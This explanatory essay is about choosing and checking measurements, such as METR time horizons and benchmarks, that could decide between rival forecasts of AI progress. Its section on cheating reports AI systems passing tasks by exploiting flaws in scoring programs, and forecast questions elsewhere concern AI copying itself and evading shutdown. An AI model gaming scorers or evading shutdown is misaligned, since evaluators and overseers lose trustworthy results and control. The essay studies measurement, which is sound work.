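Most of the evidence comes late because it grows with the square of the gap between the forecasts. After 20 months, a one-hour horizon has grown to 32 hours on B's trend and to just over 7 on A's. With a spread of one doubling, even that difference is only just enough to decide between them.

Expected evidence is an average, so a single measurement may provide less. At 20 months, the measurement has only a 50% chance of favouring the right forecaster by 10 to 1 or more, and a 14% chance of favouring the wrong one. Forecasters who want an 80% chance of a 10 to 1 result for the right forecaster would need to wait about 29 months.

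The table also assumes that the forecasters are as sure about a distant date as about a near one, but few are. Suppose each is unsure of the growth rate he predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 doublings a month. For B that means doubling times between roughly 3.3 and 5 months, and for A between 5 and 11. The resulting uncertainty grows in proportion to the gap between the forecasts. Adding it to a measurement error of one doubling cuts the expected evidence to about 3 to 1 at 20 months and 6 to 1 at 40 months, and it never quite reaches 10 to 1, however long they wait. With forecasts this vague, no date will separate them on this quantity alone, so the forecasters need a different quantity or sharper predictions.

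A forecast that growth will level off needs a separate calculation from a forecast of slower growth throughout, because its curve stays close to the exponential for much longer.

### What the theory of experiments adds

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley (1956) proposed judging an experiment by how much uncertainty the experimenter can expect it to remove. He measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and, for two possibilities, highest at even odds. The expected reduction therefore depends on the starting odds. A reader who already gives forecast B a 99% chance of being right can expect to learn little from any test of B against A.

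George Box and William Hill (1967), in *Discrimination Among Mechanistic Models*, gave a rule for choosing the next experiment when several models compete. They maximised an upper bound on the reduction in entropy because the exact reduction was hard to compute. For each pair of models, they added the two expected log likelihood ratios, calculated by assuming each model in turn is true, and weighted the sum by the product of the models' current probabilities. With only two forecasters, the weight is the same for every candidate measurement, so the rule is to pick the measurement with the largest sum.

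Most models have parameters that their supporters can adjust after the results are in. Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov (1975), in *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models*, allowed for this with a criterion called T-optimality. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, works out how closely the rival could fit the results of each possible experiment if its parameters were adjusted to fit best, and picks the experiment where that best fit is worst.

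This matters for A and B if they haven't fixed the starting value. Suppose they have one measurement now and one later, each with a spread of one doubling. If B's trend is right, A can claim that today's measurement came out too low and raise his whole line, which halves the sum of his squared misses. The wait for expected evidence of 10 to 1 then grows from 20 months to 28. Writing down the starting value, as the template requires, avoids this delay.

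Psychologists have taken the approach furthest. In adaptive design optimisation, a computer works out after each answer which question would be most informative next. *Adaptive Design Optimization* (Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to the question of whether memories fade along a power curve or an exponential one. There the experimenter has to decide how long to wait before testing recall, which is much like choosing the date for an AI measurement. *Knowing what to know* explains that the probabilities after one trial become the starting probabilities for the next, and that the experimenter has to supply the first set. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* notes that the number of trials isn't fixed in advance, so an experiment can stop once the answer is clear.

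Forecasters can't rerun AI progress under different conditions, but they can decide after each result what to watch next, and they can pool results. If A and B measured the horizon at 5, 10 and 15 months and the deviations were independent, the expected evidence would total about 7.5 to 1, nearly as much as a single measurement at 20 months would give. In practice, a trend that is above its forecast at 10 months will probably still be above it at 15, so the real total is lower.

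There is some evidence that calculating the choice works better than making it by judgement. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a study by Balietti and colleagues (2018), who asked experts in economics and the behavioural sciences to set two variables of an economic game so that rival models would make the most different predictions. The experts chose a design that was more expensive and less informative than the one a computer found. Those models made exact predictions, whereas forecasters of AI usually have to invent part of their distributions, so the calculated figures for AI are rougher.

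### A search for questions that would settle a dispute

Most disputes about AI are less clear-cut than a disagreement between two trend lines. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find good test questions for one of the largest disputes, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

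The institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, most of which were moderated. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's minds, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions meant to take ten minutes each to forecast and four meant to take about an hour each.

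The skeptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figure credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little.

**Value of information** is the study's measure of how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change their belief. For example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and she thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The published value for this question matches Lindley's expected reduction in entropy, with logarithms to base 10. The raw number means little to most people,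 so Rosenberg and colleagues also divide it by the value of a perfect oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice's question, the result is about 2%.

**Value of discrimination** measures how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. For the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, it works like this:

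| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The study combines their two probabilities for METR's finding into one, 22%, and uses it to average the last two gaps. It reports an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. (Averaging the rounded figures directly gives 21.7, so the reduction is somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 points.)

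Almost all of that small reduction comes from Blake and Yael's disagreement about what METR will find. If both gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because a consistent person's belief after learning the answer must equal, on average, their belief before. A question is expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they predict different answers and at least one of them would revise a belief after learning the answer. Here that person is Yael, since Blake would hardly revise his.

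The skeptics' low starting figure also limits how much they can expect to move, since someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* makes the more general point that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

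Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such questions are close to useless as measurements because they leave other people to find the evidence later. The question about alignment researchers would even be expected to widen the gap between the two groups. The skeptics think it much less likely than the concerned group does that these researchers will lower their estimates, and if the researchers don't, the concerned group will become more worried.

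The exact ranking of the questions means little because the study had 22 participants, who made most of their forecasts in ten minutes. They also considered cruxes one at a time, so the study doesn't show how much several surprises together would change their forecasts. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a benchmark result will settle a dispute about the fate of humanity.

### Soon, or close to the dispute

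A question can clearly separate two groups of forecasters and still have no bearing on their disagreement. The next table uses each group's median probability for four of the study's questions, all of which resolve by 2030. One can calculate from these medians how strongly each answer would test which group forecasts the near future better, first supposing that the concerned group is right and then that the skeptics are. The last column gives the study's own figures for how much the median member would learn about catastrophe from the answer.

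| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected evidence on short-run forecasting | Share of an oracle's value (concerned, skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 3.9 or 3.1 to 1 | 0%, 0% |
| METR or a similar group reports self-copying and evasion of shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.8 or 1.3 to 1 | 1.35%, 0.90% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 1.3 or 1.1 to 1 | 2.43%, 0% |
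| US economy grows 4% a year or more from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 1.1 or 1.1 to 1 | 0%, 0% |

The question about testing rules is by far the best test of short-run forecasting, but its answer would not change the median member's view of catastrophe in either group. If the rules are adopted, the concerned group will deserve credit for forecasting American policy. The institute admits it is an open question how much that credit should extend to the group's view of 2100.

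Strong evidence for a forecaster's short-run trend can be weak evidence for his long-run view. Suppose B's short-run trend has a 60% chance of holding if his long-run view is right and a 40% chance if A's is right. A measurement that favours B's trend by 10 to 1 then favours his long-run view by only 1.4 to 1. More precise measurement wouldn't help much, since even certainty that the trend held would favour his long-run view by only 1.5 to 1. To get stronger evidence, the forecasters need a quantity that depends more on which long-run view is right.

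Scientists who design tests for several theories at once face the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, notes that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral tests. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction.

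The alternative is to wait for a measurement closer to the dispute. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. For the median member, it was about 9% as informative as an oracle and nearly four times as informative as the best question for 2030, but the answer may take 40 years longer. A somewhat faster economic test, from *Five Hinge‑Questions*, is whether any G7 country has three straight years of 6% growth in GDP per head before general-purpose robots are common. Even that test takes three years from the start of the boom, and by then few investors or governments will still need the forecast.

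Better questions can reduce the trade-off. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A popular question about machines reaching human intelligence scored only 0.14% of an oracle's value. A question's popularity is evidently a poor guide to how informative it is, although eight raters is very few. The researchers consider the amount of work involved to be the interview method's main drawback.

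### Comparing the candidates

In disputes about capabilities, the choice is usually among a few familiar quantities. The table compares five of them for A and B's disagreement about how fast AI systems are becoming able to do long technical tasks.

| Quantity | Separation | Noise | Delay | Cost | Closeness to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | Large, but only for a short period | Low for one test | Days | Low | Weak, since it covers one kind of task |
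| Time horizon | Grows steadily, if the trends differ | High for one model | Weeks | High, since skilled people must do the tasks | Close |
| Capability index | Grows steadily, but needs a translation | Lower, since it pools many tests | Weeks | Low, once the scores exist | Moderate |
| Research speed-up | Potentially large | Very high | Months | High | Very close to disputes about AI improving itself |
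| Revenue | Large, but partly for other reasons | Low, where accounts are public | Months | Low | Indirect |

A benchmark can be an excellent test of rival forecasts if it is measured on the right date. Suppose A and B both expect scores on a new benchmark to climb from 10% to 90% within a year, but A expects the halfway point a year later than B does. Midway between their two halfway points, B predicts 90% and A predicts 10%, so almost any result will decide between them. A year before B's halfway point, both predict about 1% or less, and a year after A's, both predict about 99%. The benchmark is useful for perhaps a year and a half, and the forecasters have to guess in advance when that will be.

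An index avoids this by pooling benchmarks of different difficulty. However, people who think in time horizons must convert their forecasts into index points, and such conversions can be far off. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) used the usual relation between Anthropic's version of the index and METR's results to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos, and called it a key figure to watch. METR measured an early version at 3 hours 6 minutes, about half his prediction.

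That result was also a weak test of the acceleration Todd was asking about. With a doubling every four months, the record would have risen from 1.5 hours to about two hours in the two months between releases. If steady progress predicted two hours and an acceleration predicted six, each with a spread of one doubling, the measured value favours steady progress by only 1.3 to 1. Todd had warned that a single data point barely changes the best estimate of a trend.

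His essay also shows why the terms should say whose progress counts. Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch's index but about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's. A commenter explained that both readings came from Anthropic's data, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so a jump for Anthropic could be ordinary progress for the frontier as a whole.

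Forecasters like revenue because it is hard to fake. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark, and reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and total growth can speed up even when each company's growth rate is constant, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Two companies of equal size that grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year will together grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. Forecasters who choose revenue should therefore predict it company by company. Revenue may also be more relevant to the long run than it seems, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind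 today's AI, scored 1.68% of an oracle's value, above most of their other questions.

Research speed-up bears most directly on whether AI will accelerate its own development, but it is also the hardest quantity to measure. For Mythos, Todd compares the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with an outside estimate of 1.6-fold. The two figures differ by 1.3 doublings, even though both are for the same model at the same company.

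For A and B the time horizon remains the best choice, preferably at 80%, because the 80% horizon has more room to grow within the existing tasks. Todd notes that the longest task in METR's suite at the time took 30 hours. On B's trend, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 to 14 hours, would pass 30 hours in about five months. The 80% horizon, starting from the 3.1 hours of Mythos, would take 13 months. Even then, with a spread of one doubling, the expected evidence for one trend over the other would be only 2.6 to 1, so the 80% horizon would exceed the longest task before the measurements could settle which forecast was better.

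## Checking that the instrument still measures the same thing

METR will probably have to change its test before the measurements can settle the dispute between A and B. Changing the test can shift scores even when AI systems have not improved, so anyone comparing the two forecasts must first work out how much of the shift came from the test.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a score depends on besides the AI system: the benchmark and its version, the prompts and surrounding software, the computing budget, the judge of the answers and the date. The check then goes as follows:

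1. Write down these settings for the scores from which the forecasters started.
2. Write down the settings for the later score and note every difference.
3. For each difference, look for systems with scores under both settings.
4. Use those systems to estimate how far the change moved the scores.
5. Calculate the likelihood ratio with and without the correction. If it barely changes, the difference in settings doesn't matter.

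### A changed task suite

METR documented its move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 unusually well. Its website describes the new version as the same methodology with a larger suite. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a system could easily get credit for without doing the work.

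METR gives old and new 50% horizons for seven leading systems:

| System | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

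The older systems moved down and the newer ones up, so the trend became steeper. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who had predicted exactly 165 days would now seem too cautious, even though the AI systems had not changed.

Two comparisons make the change look smaller than it is. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on both versions, but both trends use the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not re-measure. The new post-2023 doubling time also lies within the old confidence interval. However, METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily.

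A better check is to score every system on only the tasks that both versions share, using one set of human times. By METR's counts, 102 tasks are the same in both versions and another 13 differ only in their human times. Using only these 115 tasks would remove the effect of the new tasks, but it would leave fewer long tasks, which evaluators need to measure the best systems.

The times people take to complete the tasks are part of the instrument too. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR adopted that method, a forecast of 10 hours would need converting to the new scale.

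### Linking the old scale to the new

Sometimes nobody can run the old test again, for instance because a company has withdrawn the system. The alternative is to link the two versions, much as exam boards do when they compare results from different years. The evaluator takes the systems with scores on both versions and fits a line. For time horizons, on the scale of doublings, it is

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

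If *b* is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. If *b* is 1.2, each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.2 doublings on the new one, so growth looks 20% faster.

Costa fitted this line to seven systems, using METR's values as of August 2026, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). The new version therefore seems to stretch the scale, but the evidence is weak. The audit is a single-author preprint. With seven systems, it had only about a 63% chance of detecting a stretch of this size, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the slope too low.

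Such a link can change which forecast seems more accurate. Suppose A and B predicted doubling times of seven and four months on the old version, and the measured doubling time on the new version is five months. Without conversion, that growth rate is slightly closer to B's. Costa's slope converts it to six months on the old scale, which is closer to A's. The ends of the confidence interval give 5.1 months, which is almost exactly halfway between the two forecasts in growth rate, and 7 months, which matches A's forecast.

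The seven systems in METR's January table give a slope of 1.26, but almost all of the excess over 1 comes from the two versions of GPT-4. The slope for the other five systems, all released in 2025, is 1.03, which means their new horizons are higher by roughly the same proportion, about 23% on average. Costa tried leaving out one system at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. That check can't show how much the slope depends on the GPT-4 versions, because at least one of them always remains at the low end of the line. Still, five systems are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2.

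The choice of line matters most for forecasts far beyond the systems used to fit it. A forecast of 10 hours on version 1.0 becomes about 18 hours on version 1.1 with the line through all seven systems, and about 13 hours with the line through the recent five. These results differ by half a doubling, as much as the standard deviation that A and B gave their own forecasts. No system in the table exceeds five and a half hours, so the data can't show which line is right at 10 hours.

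Evaluators should also choose the scale before they see the slope relating scores on the two tests. Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems scored on both. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in raw percentages. Even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability, since MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required.

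*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extends linking to many benchmarks at once, and the Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work. An evaluator can then compare two systems that never took the same test, if other systems' scores link the two tests.

METR's November 2026 suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced, needs its own link to earlier results. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. Because task length and type changed together, either could explain why a system does worse than its old horizon suggests. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs the same systems' results on the old tasks, on longer tasks that a program can check, and on the open-ended tasks. A forecast written for version 1.1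 was about tasks with checkable answers, so results on the open-ended tasks should not count when scoring it.

Human completion times are also less certain for longer tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and relied on estimates for the others. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and it may be hard to find experienced programmers who can spare that much time.

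### A corrected calculation

A horizon can change even if the tasks and the AI's answers stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR fixed on 3 March. Its fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong system, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, making the horizon too high. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier systems less.

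This kind of change is the easiest to handle because METR kept the results and could recalculate every horizon. The comparison should use corrected values for both the starting point and the result. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, or more than a month of progress on B's trend, so mixing old and new values would put B at a disadvantage.

The corrected method still gives odd results near the top of the suite. In Claude Opus 4.6's results, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the record strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve flatter than the results on hard tasks suggested. Forecasters can reduce this problem by agreeing to use one slope for all systems. Of the methods METR compared, that one best predicted results on tasks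 left out of the fit.

### A ceiling

The highest achievable score on an ordinary benchmark may be below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%.

METR's horizon has no maximum score, but it becomes harder to measure as a system solves more of the hardest tasks, because fewer failures remain to show where its success rate drops to 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called version 1.1 of the task suite nearly saturated, and METR later described measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, its value before the March correction, to 8 or 20 hours.

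The template counts a result above the ceiling as a lower bound, which weakens the evidence. Suppose A predicted 10 hours and B 20, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. If a system's horizon is 40 hours and the test can measure it, the result favours B by 4.5 to 1. If the test shows only "at least 16 hours", that result had a 25% chance under A and a 63% chance under B, so it still favours B, but only by 2.5 to 1.

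The 80% horizon has more room below the ceiling, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, but it depends more on the choice of curve. In METR's tests of recent systems, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Forecasters who choose the 80% horizon should therefore agree on the curve as well.

### How cheating counts

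AI systems sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is 18 months of progress on B's trend and 32 months on A's.

Counting a cheating run as a failure gives the lowest horizon, and counting it as a success gives the highest. Counting it as a failure suits a forecast about work that an AI system will complete, because a faked result isn't finished work. But this may understate the system's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs overstates its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

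With A forecasting 10 hours and B forecasting 20, a result of 11.3 hours favours A by 1.4 to 1. A result of 71 hours would favour B by 10 to 1, which would count as decisive if 71 hours weren't far above the ceiling. If the terms don't say how to count cheating, and different rules would favour different forecasters, the result should count for neither, because choosing a rule afterwards would mean choosing the winner.

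### A changed harness

When METR moved to version 1.1, it also replaced Vivaria, the software it had used to run its tests, with Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of this switch, METR ran five systems on the old tasks with both programs. Under Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Comparing the results task by task, METR found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3. On the new tasks, three systems got almost the same horizons with either program. METR could therefore attribute most of the change between versions to the tasks and to chance.

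Harness effects can be much larger. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its interactive reasoning test. Astra got 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so a forecast that Astra would score at least 90% by that date would be correct only if the Provider Adapter harness counted.

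The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the foundation treats its score as the like-for-like figure. The adapter shows what the model can do with software built around its strengths, which is closer to what a customer might buy. A forecast about "the best AI system" could reasonably use the higher score, but a forecast that extrapolates earlier scores should keep the harness that produced them. Otherwise, a software improvement that might have helped last year's models too would be counted as one month's AI progress.

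### Faulty and leaked questions

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise a system's score without any gain in ability, because right answers that were marked wrong now count. An evaluator can re-mark old answers if only the key changed, but has to rerun the old systems on any problem whose wording changed.

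SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, had a second fault that re-marking can't fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are about 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass even a faulty test, so a score above 84% might reflect skill, luck or memory. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, used this benchmark to check its main result, so these faults affect that check too.

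The usual test for leaks is to compare public questions with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out generally changed a model's 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the drop came from a handful of tasks in optimising AI code, which this model is unusually good at. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That is plausible, because removing the public tasks also removed that kind of work. A cleaner test would compare public and private tasks of the same kind.

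### When one doubling is easier than the next

Forecasters who predict in doublings usually treat each one as an equal amount of progress. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested whether METR's data support this. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve *f* that is the same for all AI systems and never falls:

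ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

*f* is close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch, which reflects their finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. On all 12 measures they used, the curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

An increase in the time horizon from 2 minutes to 30 is 3.9 doublings, which would take about 27 months at one doubling every seven months. But a modest gain in ability could move an AI system through most of that range. If that happened in a year, a forecaster who had expected the seven-month rate would have been badly wrong about the horizon but perhaps not far wrong about ability.

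The effect on METR's published trend is smaller than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted α, their direct estimate of each system's ability. After they adjusted its zero point and unit, it matched METR's horizons with an *R*² of 0.996. METR's straight line seems to average out the flat stretch, so the published figures work as a scale of ability, although its labels in minutes are unreliable between 2 and 30. For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore barely affects a forecast of METR's published horizon from one hour to ten, but it is a reason not to treat the trend of the GPT-4 years as a record of the tasks that AI could do.

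It matters more for the future, because nothing guarantees that tasks longer than 30 hours will continue the straight line. Suppose that between 30 and 120 hours, each doubling of task length adds only a third as much difficulty as usual. If AI ability keeps growing at the pace that used to double the horizon every six months, the horizon will double every two months in that range. B would then seem right to have predicted an acceleration, even though AI ability grew no faster than before. A stretch where difficulty rises unusually fast would likewise make A look more accurate than it was. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time, which would reveal such stretches even when a check on the straight line would miss them. Forecasters could also agree to compare growth in α.

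The time a task takes humans may also fail to predict its difficulty for models at all. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Below that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, compared with 1.8 at METR's usual β of about 0.6.

### When to rescore, link or void

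Old runs should be rescored if they still exist and only the scoring has changed, whether through a corrected formula, a repaired answer key, new human completion times or an agreed rule on cheating. The new scoring should apply to the forecasts' starting values as well as the result, and a forecast of a level should be multiplied by the same factor as its starting value. If the tasks have changed but enough old ones remain, the comparison should use the tasks that both versions share.

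If the tasks or the harness changed and the old test can't be run on the new systems, the two versions can be **linked** using systems scored on both. Those systems should cover the range of the forecast, including its upper end, and the link should not depend on two near-identical models at one extreme. The uncertainty of the link should be added to that of the forecasts. With as few systems as METR's table contains, the result should be called decisive only if it stays decisive at both ends of the confidence interval for the link's slope.

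**Void** the comparison in any of these cases:

- no system has scores on both versions, and they share no tasks
- the permissible ways of scoring the result favour different forecasters, and the terms don't choose between them
- leaked questions may explain the lead, and there are no comparable private ones
- human time no longer predicts success on the new tasks, by a limit such as METR's 0.25

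If the terms don't specify a treatment, the arbiter should choose one of these before learning which forecaster each favours. Someone else can prepare the data with the forecasters' names removed. The choice applies to both forecasts, and if the result is void, the odds don't change.

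## Sampling tasks, models and dates

Even when the test stays the same, a result depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose and which AI systems existed on the chosen date. A comparison of forecasts relies on four samples, and a large sample of one kind can't make up for a small sample of another.

| Sample | What it can support a conclusion about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How a system would do on other tasks of the same kind | Kinds of task that the evaluator left out |
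| Runs | How reliably a system does these particular tasks | How it would do on other tasks |
| AI systems | How fast ability grows among systems like those tested | Untested systems, including those that companies keep internal |
| Forecast questions | How well a forecaster predicts answers to similar questions | Questions whose answers depend on other causes |

### How many tasks a comparison needs

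Suppose an AI system attempts every task in a test once and completes 60% of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees. The score then estimates the success rate in that population. Its typical error, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. With 50 tasks it is about 7 percentage points, and with 200 about 3.5. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a score of 60% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 74%.

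If A predicted a score of 55% and B predicted 65%, a test of 50 tasks could easily favour the wrong one. The usual planning formula, for two forecasts a distance δ apart, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For forecasts 10 points apart, the formula gives about 190 independent tasks. It takes about 240 to have an 80% chance of reaching a likelihood ratio of at least 10 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster. Both numbers apply when A and B predicted exact scores, and any uncertainty in their forecasts raises them. Halving δ quadruples the number of tasks. Detecting a 3-point difference between two models can take more than 700 questions by Miller's formula.

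A time horizon estimate depends most on tasks near the length at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. METR's version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which give a standard error of 9 percentage points at a 50% success rate. With METR's usual slope, the success rate near that length falls by about 15 points per doubling of task length, so 9 points correspond to 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5 in the horizon. This figure is rough because the shorter tasks also help to place the curve.

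### Tasks that come in families

METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. A system that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If *m* is the average family size and ρ the correlation between results within a family, then

effective number of tasks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

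Here *m* is 2.9. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 228 tasks give as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the standard error at 60% success rises from 3.2 points to 4.5. The effective number of tasks would be lower if a few families were much larger than the rest. At that correlation, a family can never give more information than two independent tasks, however many tasks an evaluator adds to it, so improving precision much further requires new families.

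The effect can be severe in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages. DROP is therefore about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this correction using decades-old methods.

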